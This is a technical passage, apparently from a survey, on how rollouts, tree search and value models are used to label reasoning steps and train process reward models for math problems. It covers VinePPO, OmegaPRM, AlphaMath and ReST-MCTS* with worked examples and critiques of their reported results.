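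Rollouts from late steps are short, so M × k rollouts use only about half as many tokens as M × k complete solutions. But the number of tokens grows with the square of the solution's length, because doubling the length while keeping steps the same size doubles both the number of starting points and the average rollout length. The developer discards all of these rollouts once the labels exist, but a PRM trained on the labels can score later solutions without more rollouts.

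### VinePPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how far each update can change the policy. It estimates the advantages using a second model, called a value network or critic, which learns during training to predict the final reward from each state. The critic is usually as large as the policy.

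Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO in 2024 to replace the critic with rollouts. The policy first writes a solution, which the program splits into steps, for example at line breaks. The program then returns to each intermediate state by feeding the prefix back into the model, and samples K new rollouts from it. With R₁ to R_K as their rewards, the estimates are

V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

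Â(s,a) = V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Every token in the step receives the advantage Â, and the rest of PPO stays the same. Because the current policy generates the rollouts, V̂ is an unbiased estimate of that policy's value even when K is 1. The estimates go out of date once an update changes the policy, so VinePPO has to sample new rollouts throughout training.

The rollouts must also use the same policy, length limit and answer checker as the original solutions. Zhang points out that changing any of these changes the quantity being estimated. For instance, if rollouts have a tighter token limit than the solutions, some that would have succeeded will count as failures, and the average will be too low.

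Kazemnejad and colleagues compared both kinds of estimate with a reference computed from much larger samples of rollouts. The critic sometimes gave high values to hopeless states and low values to states from which the policy almost always succeeded. Its average error grew as solutions progressed, while VinePPO's shrank because the outcome becomes more certain towards the end, which reduces p(1−p). The critic did barely better than chance at picking the best of several next steps from the same state.

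Raising K from 1 to 3 to 9 improved the trained model's accuracy. Even with K = 9, the estimates are rough. At a success rate of 0.5, each value has a standard error of 0.17 and the advantage has one of 0.24, which is larger than the true effect of most steps. Training can tolerate this because the errors are random and each update averages over many steps. Averaging doesn't correct the errors of a critic that consistently overrates a certain kind of state, so those errors push the policy in the same wrong direction every time.

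VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO on both GSM8K and MATH, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model (RhoMath) and a 7-billion-parameter one (DeepSeekMath). The extra rollouts made each update slower, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with up to nine times fewer updates and in up to three times less wall-clock time. It also used less memory because it had no critic.

### Fewer starting points

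Estimating values at fewer places reduces M × k. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places segment boundaries according to where the policy was unsure, because a value can hardly change across a run of tokens that the policy was almost certain to write. In the paper's SPO-chain method, each segment contains five low-probability tokens, and nine independent rollouts start from each boundary. RhoMath reached 56.7 per cent on GSM8K with this method, more than with VinePPO, and generating the data took less time. Shortening the segments to two low-probability tokens each helped only slightly.

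In the same experiments, RhoMath reached 45.7 per cent with GRPO, a widely used method that gives every token in a solution the same advantage. Segment values account for only part of the 11-point gap, because SPO-chain also restricts its updates to low-probability tokens. When Guo and colleagues added that restriction to GRPO, its accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. Segment values therefore added 3.1 points when both methods used the restriction and 9.3 points when neither did (55.0 against 45.7).

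For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their comparison because they considered it too inefficient, and they organised their own rollouts into a tree to reuse them. On the short GSM8K problems, however, their tree method came second to SPO-chain, which uses independent rollouts.

### How developers use these rollouts now

Independent rollouts remain a standard way to label training data, though newer systems often look at how a step changes the success rate. A hard label treats a step that raises the rate from 10 to 50 per cent the same as one that lowers it from 60 to 55. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took 16 rollouts after each chunk of reasoning and tried several alternatives to the hard label. One marks a chunk as good if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. Both rates are estimates, so noise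 in either can change the label. With a threshold of 0.8 and 16 rollouts on each side, a chunk that leaves the true rate at 50 per cent would be marked bad 28 per cent of the time.

Xiong and colleagues used the labels to train a judge, a language model that writes an analysis of each chunk before giving its verdict. On ProcessBench, their 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 with the ratio labels and 53.8 with hard labels. An ordinary classifier, which gives a verdict without analysis, scored 35.7 with the ratio labels and 38.9 with hard labels. The type of judge mattered more than the type of label, and the ratio labels helped only the judges trained with reinforcement learning.

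Labelling the data for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, even after the team had trained the model to divide its solutions into an average of 6.8 steps instead of 9.9. Models that reason at length before answering often produce more than 150 steps when their output is split at paragraph breaks. With 16 rollouts per step, labelling one such solution would take at least 2,400 rollouts, and the team did not attempt it.

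Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, instead label a step correct if the estimated success rate after it is more than half the rate from the question alone. Trained on only 50,000 labelled steps, their PRM picked a correct answer from 128 attempts by Phi-3-mini on 57.2 per cent of MATH500 problems. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data did so on 48.8 per cent, below the 51.6 per cent achieved by majority vote. The improvement can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because Sun and colleagues also used two completers and took more samples on hard problems.

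In 2026, researchers also used rollouts to check critics. *TPPO* (2026) takes states at fixed relative positions in each response, samples continuations from them to estimate how value changes, and compares these changes with the critic's predictions. The number of starting points doesn't depend on the response's length. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) also studies how well critics track changes in value within a response, and notes that VinePPO's rollouts can require a lot of compute as responses get longer.

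Rollouts are even slower for agents. *ProAct* (2026) estimated values with random moves instead, because a 4-billion-parameter model needed 3 to 6 seconds for each move in a game. In the puzzle game 2048, more than 1,000 random continuations took under 3 seconds. As in the early Go programs, these estimates measure a position's value under random play, not under the agent's policy.

### Compared with a tree

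Independent rollouts avoid the selection and stopping biases of an adaptive search because their number and location don't depend on earlier results. Their average outcome estimates the policy's value, which VinePPO needs to compute advantages. Once a solution exists, all M × k rollouts can run in parallel, whereas a tree search normally waits for earlier results before choosing where to sample next.

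Unlike rollouts in a tree search, each independent rollout informs the estimate for only one state. Independent rollouts also evaluate only the steps that the original solution took. In the ten-step algebra example, they can show that step 7 has an advantage of −0.55, but not which seventh step would have been better. The rollouts from the state before step 7 do try other continuations, but each continuation typically appears only once, and a single success or failure is weak evidence. A tree search keeps several candidate steps from the same state and can return to the promising ones.

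Both approaches work poorly when success is rare. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) models a long problem as a series of forks where the policy must choose the right branch each time. If it does so half the time and ten forks remain, one rollout in 1,024 will succeed on average, and nine rollouts will all fail 99 per cent of the time. The number of rollouts needed grows exponentially with the number of forks. A tree search that evaluates its leaves with rollouts has the same problem, since those rollouts must also choose correctly at every remaining fork. The paper therefore recommends a learned value model, used alone or inside a search, provided that it can distinguish a 1-in-1,000 chance of success from a 1-in-500 chance.

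## OmegaPRM: locating the first error with a tree of rollouts

Math-Shepherd samples rollouts from every step of a solution, including the steps after a fatal mistake, where nearly all of them fail. This takes a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) used about 23,000 A100 hours to run eight rollouts from each of nearly a million steps. A Google DeepMind team had already proposed OmegaPRM, which needs less compute, in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It follows a suggestion from the OpenAI team behind PRM800K that a PRM only needs labels up to the first mistake. OmegaPRM finds that mistake by binary search and stores the rollouts in a tree, so that later searches can start from them.

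### Binary search

OmegaPRM begins with a solution whose final answer is wrong. It cuts the solution at the midpoint and samples k rollouts from there. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second half. If they all fail, it looks in the first half. It keeps halving until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so three tests are enough to identify step 7 as the first error.

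The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of steps M, so the search needs about k × log₂M rollouts instead of k × M. Luo and colleagues aimed for 16 pieces per solution and used k = 8, which takes four tests and 32 rollouts, compared with 128 rollouts for testing every piece. OmegaPRM stops halving when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. It doesn't split at line breaks, so a cut can fall in the middle of a sentence.

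Binary search saves less compared with a labeller that tests steps in order and stops at the first error, since that labeller also skips the later steps. Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on 800 wrong solutions of about ten steps each, with 48 rollouts per test. Binary search tested 3.3 steps per solution, while the forward labeller tested 5.3. Binary search used 36 per cent fewer rollouts and 45 per cent fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens is probably larger because binary search skips many early steps, where rollouts are longest.

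Sun and colleagues then adjusted the starting point because the first error tends to come earlier in hard problems, but this barely reduced the number of tests. Adapting the number of rollouts to the problem's difficulty helped much more, and together the two changes cut token use by 64 per cent compared with working forwards.

### What a misleading test does

Binary search works if every test before the first error comes out positive and every test after it comes out negative. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that at least one of the k rollouts from an error-free prefix reaches the correct answer, and that no rollout from a prefix containing an error does.

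Suppose the first error is in piece 13 of 16, and the model succeeds only 10 per cent of the time from the midpoint, after piece 8. By the (1−p)ⁿ rule for hard labels, the chance that all eight rollouts from there fail is 43 per cent. If they do, the search moves to pieces 1 to 8, which are all correct. If the tests after pieces 4, 6 and 7 then come out positive, it labels piece 8 as the first error and never returns to the second half, where the error is. Testing after every piece could reveal the mistake, because successes after pieces 9 to 12 would suggest that the eight failures after piece 8 were bad luck.

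False zeros are most likely to mislead the search when the error comes late. If the error is in piece 16, all four tests fall on sound prefixes, and a false zero in any of them sends the search into the wrong half. The chance of this is less than 2 per cent if the success rate at each tested point is 0.5, 21 per cent if it is 0.3, and 89 per cent if it is 0.1.

The search can also err in the opposite direction, when a rollout repairs a mistake. In the ten-step algebra solution, the dropped minus sign in step 7 left a success rate of 0.05, so at least one of eight rollouts from the prefix ending with step 7 will succeed about a third of the time. When one does, the search places the first error at a later step. A soft label for step 7 would still be low, usually 1/8 here, but a hard label would mark the step as correct.

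To reduce both kinds of error, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts for each of their 12,000 training questions from MATH and dropped every question that the model always or never got right. A question that the model solves once in 32 attempts can still stay in, and at that success rate eight rollouts from the start would all fail 78 per cent of the time.

Binary search would save the most rollouts on very long solutions. At 16 rollouts per test, the 150-step solutions that *StepWiser* did not attempt to label would each need 128 rollouts instead of 2,400. But models that write such long solutions often notice and correct their own mistakes, so the assumption that a solution never recovers from an error is least plausible there. Yang and colleagues also found that the labels depend heavily on which model completes the solution. When two models of similar size labelled the same 1,000 long-reasoning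 solutions, their hard labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

### The tree and its selection rule

A single binary search produces dozens of rollouts, and many of them end in wrong answers. OmegaPRM keeps these failed rollouts for further searches. If three of eight rollouts from a state fail, each failure is a new wrong solution that shares an opening that looks sound with the others. The next search only has to examine what follows that opening.

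The tree's root is the question, and each search for a first error adds nodes at the positions it tested before that error. Each node stores MC(s), the share of its k rollouts that succeeded, and N(s), the number of times the program has selected it. A pool holds the rollouts from every state where MC(s) is strictly between 0 and 1. It excludes states where MC(s) is 1, because they have no wrong answer to investigate, and states where it is 0, because the program assumes they are already wrong. A correct state whose k rollouts all fail therefore never gets a second set of rollouts, whereas an ordinary UCT search would eventually return to it.

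For each rollout r from a state s, the program calculates

Q(s,r) = α^(1−MC(s)) × β^(len(r)/L)

where len(r) is the rollout's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. The first factor rises with the state's success rate, and the second falls as the rollout gets longer. The program then adds an exploration term,

U(s) = c_puct × √(ΣN(sᵢ)) / (1 + N(s))

with c_puct = 0.125, and takes the rollout with the highest total out of the pool.

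The rule favours wrong answers from promising states. Luo and colleagues expected a PRM to learn most from mistakes that the model should have avoided, an idea they took from the OpenAI team's practice of showing its annotators convincing wrong answers. Suppose two failed rollouts are each 250 tokens long. The first has a Q of 0.87 because it comes from a state where seven of eight rollouts succeeded, and the second has a Q of 0.52 because only one of eight succeeded from its state. After 25 selections in total, a state that has never been selected gets a bonus of 0.63, and one that has been selected twice gets 0.21. If the stronger state had already been selected twice and the weaker one never, the weaker one would score higher, by 1.14 to 1.08.

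This Q ranks finished rollouts whose reward is already known to be 0, so despite its name it is not an action value. A failed rollout with a Q of 0.87 is a good candidate for the next search. Ma and colleagues, who reuse the formula in AMCS, point out that it doesn't average results over time as standard tree search does. Their version gradually shifts weight from the exploration term to Q during the search.

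OmegaPRM also has no recursive backup. After a search, it updates the selected node's visit count and records the success rates of the newly tested states, but it doesn't use those results to update their ancestors' estimates. If a state's true success rate is 0.5, its estimate keeps a standard error of 0.18 no matter how many searches later take place below it. Ordinary tree search would improve that estimate with every simulation that passed through the state.

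An advantage of leaving out the backup is that the number of rollouts per state is fixed in advance, so the estimates avoid the selection bias of an adaptive search. In this respect, OmegaPRM is closer to independent rollouts than to AlphaGo's tree search. Its tree reduces the computation needed to find errors and determines which solutions to examine, but it doesn't make the step values more precise.

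### Counting the labels

Luo and colleagues ran up to 100 searches per question, which produced 15 million step labels, and trained their PRM on a random sample of 1.5 million. They report that brute-force labelling produced only 200,000 labels with the same amount of compute, which makes OmegaPRM 75 times as efficient.

It is hard to see how the method could produce a gain that large. Binary search reduces the number of positions to test in each solution, by a factor of four with 16 pieces, but not the computation each test needs. If both methods use eight rollouts per estimate, they get the same number of estimates from the same number of rollouts. OmegaPRM's rollouts may be shorter because many start late in a solution, but this can hardly account for a factor of 75.

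If the labels came from that run, the settings also imply that most of them can't have eight rollouts of their own. One hundred searches with about four tests each would produce around 400 tested states per question, but 15 million labels across at most 12,000 questions is at least 1,250 per question. The total may include pieces that the program never tested and counted as correct because they came before the error. Luo and colleagues don't break down the total.

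Later work reports a much lower yield. *MM-PRM* (2025) adapts OmegaPRM to mathematics problems with images and limits each question to 200 searches or 1,000 rollouts. This version produced about 747,000 labels from 10,000 questions, or about 75 per question.

The number of labels also overstates how much a PRM can learn from them. Labels from one tree concern the same question, and many share most of their text. They also depend on the same model, so if it has a persistent difficulty with a question, many labels will be too low together. A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. When n measurements have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is as precise as the mean of

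n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. Nobody has reported ρ for these trees, but even a modest 0.1 would make 125 labels from one question worth about 9.3 independent labels, and 1,250 worth about 9.9. On that assumption, Luo and colleagues lost almost nothing when they discarded nine tenths of their data, and generating it had gained them almost nothing either. New questions would add more information than further searches in the same trees.

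### Accuracy against the right baseline

Luo and colleagues tested the PRM with weighted majority voting. The policy generates 64 solutions to a problem, and the PRM scores each one by multiplying its step scores. The voting method then adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Gemini Pro, which the team had tuned on mathematics, and by the open-weight model Gemma 2 27B.

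| Method | MATH500, Gemini Pro | MATH500, Gemma 2 | GSM8K, Gemini Pro | GSM8K, Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 51 | 42.3 | 86.4 | 74.0 |
| Plain majority vote | 67.2 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| Vote weighted by PRM: Math-Shepherd data | 67.2 | 57.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 |
| Vote weighted by PRM: the team's own brute-force labels | 67.2 | 55.2 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Vote weighted by PRM: PRM800K | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.9 | 91.7 |
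| Vote weighted by PRM: OmegaPRM | 69.4 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 92.2 |

The paper's main result is that Gemini Pro improves from 51 to 69.4 per cent on MATH500, but most of this gain comes from voting. A plain vote over 64 solutions, which needs no PRM, reaches 67.2 per cent, so OmegaPRM adds 2.2 points, or 11 of the 500 problems. With Gemma 2, it adds 3.5 points to the vote. On GSM8K, it adds 0.9 points with Gemini Pro and 1.6 with Gemma 2.

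OmegaPRM still came first in all four columns, ahead of the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. On MATH500, it beat that PRM by nine problems with Gemini Pro and five with Gemma 2. The fairest comparison is with the brute-force labels that the team generated with its own Gemini model, since the public data sets contain solutions from other models. OmegaPRM beat those labels by 2.2 and 3.0 points on MATH500. But if they were the 200,000 labels from the efficiency test, OmegaPRM's PRM had more than seven times as much training data, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the search from that of the extra labels.

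In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran an independent comparison with similar amounts of data for each method. Google had released no code for OmegaPRM, so they used the reimplementation in *OpenR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), with up to 200 searches per question and 16 rollouts per test. They took questions from the Math-Shepherd data set and generated rollouts with a 7-billion-parameter model.

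ProcessBench scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one. A PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 30.8 when trained on OmegaPRM's labels and 27.8 when trained on Math-Shepherd's. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 25.3 and 21.8. The advantage came from hard problems. On the olympiad questions, the Qwen PRM scored 22.9 with OmegaPRM's labels and 12.7 with Math-Shepherd's, but on GSM8K it did worse with OmegaPRM's labels, scoring 44.8 against 59.2. Jia and colleagues used one of the benchmark's four parts to choose the threshold at which the OmegaPRM model calls a step wrong, but they did not tune the Math-Shepherd model this way.

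The order reversed when the PRMs were used to pick one solution from 8, 32 or 64. Averaged over three policies on MATH500, the solution picked using OmegaPRM was right 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 53.8 per cent for Math-Shepherd and 50.2 per cent for a plain majority vote. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Jia and colleagues judged solutions by their lowest step score for OmegaPRM and by the product of the step scores for Math-Shepherd, whereas Luo and colleagues had used the product. The reimplementation is also in some doubt, because the selection formula printed in *OpenR* would favour long rollouts instead of penalising them. The rerun therefore doesn't refute the original result, but it also doesn't support the idea that OmegaPRM's labels are generally better for choosing answers.

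### Soft, hard and pairwise labels

Luo and colleagues also compared three ways of training a PRM on the same kind of data and tested each on a small set of steps from MATH problems. The PRM trained on soft labels judged 70.1 per cent of the steps correctly, compared with 63.3 per cent for hard labels and 64.2 per cent for pairwise labels.

Pairwise training uses the tree's branches. Where two candidate steps follow the same prefix, the PRM learns which one to prefer. Suppose their success rates are p and q, and imagine one rollout from each. The step whose rollout succeeds while the other fails wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The first step's chance of winning is then

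p(1−q) + ½[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] = ½(1 + p − q)

If two steps have success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, their training targets are also 0.75 and 0.25. The targets reflect the difference between the two steps, but not how high their success rates are overall. Each target is 0.5 whether both steps succeed 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. That may explain why the method did worse at judging steps one at a time.

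*MM-PRM* also found that soft labels work better. When its PRM averaged the step scores, it picked a correct answer from 16 attempts 43.0 per cent of the time with soft labels and 34.4 per cent with hard ones. Soft labels did better under the five other ways of combining scores too, though by just 0.6 points when only the lowest score was used. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found little difference on unfiltered rollout labels and a clear advantage for hard labels after filtering.

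### Noise and known answers

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their labels contain false positives and negatives, and that they don't know how much this noise harms the PRM. They suggest comparing the labels with human judgements and combining the two.

As with Math-Shepherd, the labels measure the completer's chance of success, which may be higher than that of the model whose solutions the PRM later scores. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a PRM's scores with the success rates of a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model on problems with images. The scores were too high on average, and the excess was larger on a benchmark unlike the training data. More rollouts from the stronger completer would not remove this bias. To reduce it, the paper trains several PRMs and gives more weight to those that assign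 lower scores.

OmegaPRM also needs questions with known answers, because it checks every rollout against the answer key. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, could learn from games against itself because the rules of Go determine the winner. Open-ended tasks have no such rules, and Luo and colleagues say their method would need changes to work on them.

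## AlphaMath and ReST-MCTS*: a value model trained by the search it guides

OmegaPRM runs every rollout to a final answer and never averages results up its tree. AlphaGo Zero replaced rollouts with a value network that scored unfinished positions, and it trained the next version of that network on the games it played. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop for mathematics problems. A value model scores partial solutions during the search, and the averages in the finished tree become the model's next training targets.

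TS-LLM, an AlphaZero-style system that Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, had already guided its search with a trained value model, but it trained that model on the results of individual solutions instead of the averages in the tree. Retraining the policy and value model once on the search's output raised TS-LLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.9 to 56.5 per cent.

### The value head

In AlphaMath, the policy and the value model share one network. A language model normally ends in a layer that gives each possible next token a probability. AlphaMath adds a second output layer beside it, the value head, which uses a tanh function to map the network's internal state at the last token of a step to a score between −1 and 1. AlphaMath uses this score instead of a rollout.

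A finished solution gets a reward of +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A state with a success rate of p therefore has a value of 2p − 1, so 0 means an even chance. In the ten-step algebra example, where the dropped minus sign cut the success rate from 0.6 to 0.05, the value would fall from 0.2 to −0.9.

The policy writes Python code as well as text. A typical step contains some analysis, a piece of code and the output from running it. Because steps are this large, a MATH solution has only about three of them, though the search allows up to eight.

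Each simulation follows PUCT down to a leaf, where the policy proposes up to five next steps. The leaf's value is

- the true reward, +1 or −1, if the solution has reached an answer;
- the value head's prediction V(s) if it has not.

The backup averages these numbers in the usual way. After 40 simulations, the Q of each step mixes true rewards with predictions. Because written reasoning has fixed transitions, Q(s,a) is also an estimate of V(s′), and AlphaMath uses it as the target for the value head in s′. Training minimises

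loss = −log π(correct solution) + β Σ (V(s′) − Q(s,a))²

The first term makes the policy more likely to generate the correct solutions found by the search. The second moves the value head's predictions towards the averages in the tree, for states in both correct and incorrect solutions. The constant β, which is 0.1 or less, weights the second term.

### Three rounds from an untrained value head

The value head starts with random weights, and its first predictions are close to 0. In the first round, only the true rewards contain any information. Suppose ten simulations pass through a step. Four of them reach an answer, three right and one wrong, and the other six stop at unfinished states. The step's average is then

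Q = (3 − 1 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.2

The four true rewards average 0.5, so the zeros move the target closer to 0 without changing its sign. After training on such targets, the value head gives unfinished states more informative scores. If the six unfinished states average 0.5 in the next round, Q rises to 0.5.

If the search visited a state only once and found no answer below it in the search tree, the state's training target would be the value head's own prediction, and training on it would add nothing. AlphaMath largely avoids this by training only on solutions that reach an answer, so each state's average normally includes at least one true reward.

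Chen and colleagues used about 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, with final answers but no worked solutions. In each round, they built ten trees per question and sampled up to four correct and four incorrect solutions from them. Their main policy, DeepSeekMath-Base-7B, solved 33.2 per cent of the MATH test problems with two worked examples in its prompt. After three rounds, it solved 53.6 per cent with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 59.7 to 73.5 per cent.

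The search also solved more of the training problems with each round. In the first round, 83.9 per cent of the MATH questions had a correct solution in at least one of their ten trees. This rose to 93.7 per cent in the second round and 95.6 per cent in the third. But the third round worsened performance on the easier test problems, so Chen and colleagues stopped there.

Some solutions reached the right answer by luck. In one example, the code crashed at every step and the model still gave the correct answer, 126. Chen and colleagues removed such solutions from the training data, but only after the search, so the +1 from a lucky answer stayed in the averages of any earlier steps that the solution shared with other solutions.

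AlphaMath uses tree search partly because separate rollouts from every state may be inefficient, but it isn't clear that the tree reduces the number of generated steps when solutions are this short. Ten trees with 40 simulations each and five candidates per expansion can generate up to 2,000 steps per question, although simulations that end at an existing answer generate nothing new. A three-step solution has two unfinished states after the question itself, and eight independent rollouts from each would take about 24 steps, so labelling eight solutions would take about 200. The trees also have to find correct solutions to hard problems, though plain sampling can find some of those too.

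AlphaMath has no control run in which the policy trains on correct solutions from plain sampling. Feng and colleagues made that comparison for TS-LLM on GSM8K. Training on solutions from the search raised greedy accuracy from 41.4 to 47.9 per cent, while training on the correct solutions among 100 plain samples raised it to 47.5, so the search added only 0.4 points in that test.

### Wrong solutions with values near +1

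On the training questions, the Q values behaved as intended. They clustered near +1 for steps in correct solutions and leaned towards −1, with a wider spread, for steps in incorrect ones. The wider spread is reasonable because an incorrect solution can contain sound steps, and other branches from those steps may lead to correct answers.

On test questions, the values of correct solutions still clustered near +1, but those of incorrect solutions had two peaks, one near −1 and one near +1. During testing, the search has no answer key, so the value head scores finished solutions as well as unfinished ones. If it gives a wrong solution a high score, there is no true reward to lower the average.

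The value head did much better on solutions that the policy had sampled without search. Its scores for finished solutions then separated right from wrong quite clearly, even on test questions. Part of the difference is probably due to the upward bias from choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, since search tends to select wrong solutions that the value head overrates.

### Answering without a tree

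Chen and colleagues also tried the value head in a simpler procedure, *step-level beam search*. At each step, the policy generates five possible next steps for each partial solution, the value head scores them all, and the program keeps a fixed number of the best, called the width. The procedure uses no repeated simulations or backup.

The table compares methods on the MATH test set. The last column is a rough estimate based on the average solution length and the number of candidates at each step.

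| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per problem | Steps generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6% | 1.6 | 3 |
| Majority vote over 5 solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 | 14 |
| Beam search, width 1 | 62.8% | 3.1 | 15 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 66.3% | 2.3 | 33 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 66.0% | 4.7 | 57 |
| MCTS, 40 simulations | 64.0% | 10.1 | up to 200 |

Beam search with a width of 3 was 2.3 points more accurate than MCTS and took less than a quarter of the time. It was also faster than beam search with a width of 1, because the processors handle the candidates in parallel and the chosen solutions had fewer steps. They averaged 2.2 steps instead of 3.0.

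The settings favoured beam search somewhat. Beam search sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which gives more varied steps than the 0.6 used for MCTS, and Chen and colleagues found that low temperatures hurt beam search. With a width of 3, it also started from 15 possible first steps, whereas MCTS had at most five. A better-tuned MCTS might have closed the gap in accuracy, though probably not in time.

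The comparison with voting is also closer than it looks in the table. Search with a width of 1 generates about as much text as voting over five solutions and is only one point more accurate. Search with a width of 3 generates about as much as 11 or 12 complete solutions, and Chen and colleagues didn't report voting results for that many.

In AlphaMath, search was more useful for making labels than for answering questions. During labeling, the tree collects true rewards, so its averages contain information that the value head lacked, but on a new question it can only average the value head's predictions for different states. Looking further ahead may still help, but here it helped less than considering more candidates at each step.

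The value head also helped a policy that gained little from the training itself. MARIO, a version of the same base model already fine-tuned on 27,000 worked solutions, improved from 56.1 to 58.8 per cent on MATH after AlphaMath training. Beam search guided by the value head, with a width of 3, then raised its score to 68.6 per cent. None of these results shows that the labels had to come from a tree, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a value head on independent rollouts for comparison.

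### ReST-MCTS*: progress as well as success

A success rate doesn't show how much work remains. If a model almost always solves a problem, the value is close to 1 before it writes anything and stays there until the end. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, wanted a score that starts at 0, rises with each useful step and reaches 1 only at a correct answer. They define the value v of the first k steps, and the weighted reward w of step k, as

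w_k = (1 − v_(k−1)) / (m_k + 1) × (1 − 2r_k)

v_k = max(v_(k−1) + w_k, 0), with v_0 = 0

Here m_k is the *reasoning distance*, the fewest further steps needed to reach a correct answer in the tree. The fraction divides the remaining value, 1 − v_(k−1), equally among the current step and the m_k steps after it.

Here r is 0 for a step from which the search reached a correct answer and 1 for a step from which it did not, the reverse of the usual PRM convention of giving good steps high scores. It equals 1 minus Math-Shepherd's hard label, so the factor 1 − 2r is +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one.

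If a problem has a three-step solution, two steps remain after a correct first step, so w is (1 − 0)/(2 + 1) = 1/3 and v is 1/3. After a correct second step, one step remains, so w is (2/3)/(1 + 1) = 1/3 and v is 2/3. A correct third step brings v to 1.

Now suppose the second step is wrong. It makes no progress, so the distance stays at 2. Then w is −(2/3)/(2 + 1) = −2/9, and v falls to 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. The same rule gives the values for mistakes elsewhere:

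| Step | Value if correct | Value if this step is the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

A mistake in the third step leaves a value of 1/2, more than the 1/3 for a sound first step. This makes the score misleading when the search compares steps at different depths, though it does little harm when the search compares versions of the same step. The problem is worse for longer solutions, because a mistake in the last of K steps leaves a value of 1 − 3/(2K), which reaches 0.9 when K is 15. The search stops and accepts a solution at 0.9, so it could accept a long solution with a wrong ending even if the value model were perfectly trained.

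A correct step that only repeats earlier work also raises v, though it would hardly change a success rate. If the second step restates the first, the distance stays at 2 and r is still 0, so w is 2/9 and v rises from 1/3 to 5/9. A useful step would have raised v to 2/3.

### Where the labels come from

ReST-MCTS* computes these labels after the search ends. It removes unfinished branches, checks the remaining answers against the key, and computes m, r, w and v from the root downwards. It labels only states on or next to a path to a correct answer, so a problem the search never solves supplies no value labels.

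Unlike AlphaMath, ReST-MCTS* starts with a value model that has already been trained. For science questions, Zhang and colleagues took 11,554 worked solutions and assigned the first k steps of a K-step solution a value of k/K. To get examples of mistakes, they asked a weak model for the next step and assumed whatever it wrote was wrong. For mathematics, they searched for solutions with an existing policy and applied the rules above. The first value model's predictions were within 0.1 of the target 69.3 per cent of the time.

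During a search, the value model scores each new step, and the program then explores up to two steps beyond the most promising one. The program replaces that step's value with a mix of its original score and the highest score found in the later steps. Taking the highest score biases the value upward, which affects where the search goes but not the labels, because those depend on verified answers.

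### Accuracy of the values and of the search

Zhang and colleagues tested the value model by using it to help choose among 256 solutions to each problem from a Mistral-7B model that others had tuned on the MetaMATH data set. An ORM reached 86.2 per cent on GSM8K and 36.4 per cent on MATH500, and Math-Shepherd's PRM reached 87.1 and 37.3. The ReST-MCTS* value model, combined with voting, reached 87.5 and 39.0, a lead over Math-Shepherd of about five problems on GSM8K and eight or nine on MATH500. Voting may account for some of that lead, though the paper reports that the value model also beat Math-Shepherd's PRM combined with voting.

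Another test on MATH compared methods at equal token budgets. After the first round of self-training, the tree search didn't reliably beat self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled solutions. After further rounds, it reached 48.5 per cent, compared with 42.5 for self-consistency. This advantage appeared only with retraining, so the search procedure alone can't account for it.

Methods with the same token budget can take different amounts of time to run. With the paper's basic settings, the search took 108 seconds per question and solved 41.5 per cent of the MATH problems, while self-consistency took 41 seconds and solved 37.0 per cent. The search also processes long prompts many times, and the total number of tokens, including prompts, grows quickly as the search gets wider or longer.

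As with AlphaMath, a simpler search gave much of the benefit. On SciBench, a set of college-level science problems, GLM4 scored 12.7 per cent with self-consistency, 15.8 with greedy depth-first search and 16.8 with MCTS, with both searches using the same value model. GPT-3.5 scored 6.9, 8.4 and 10.1, so moving from greedy search to MCTS gave about half of its gain.

### Mixed results from self-training

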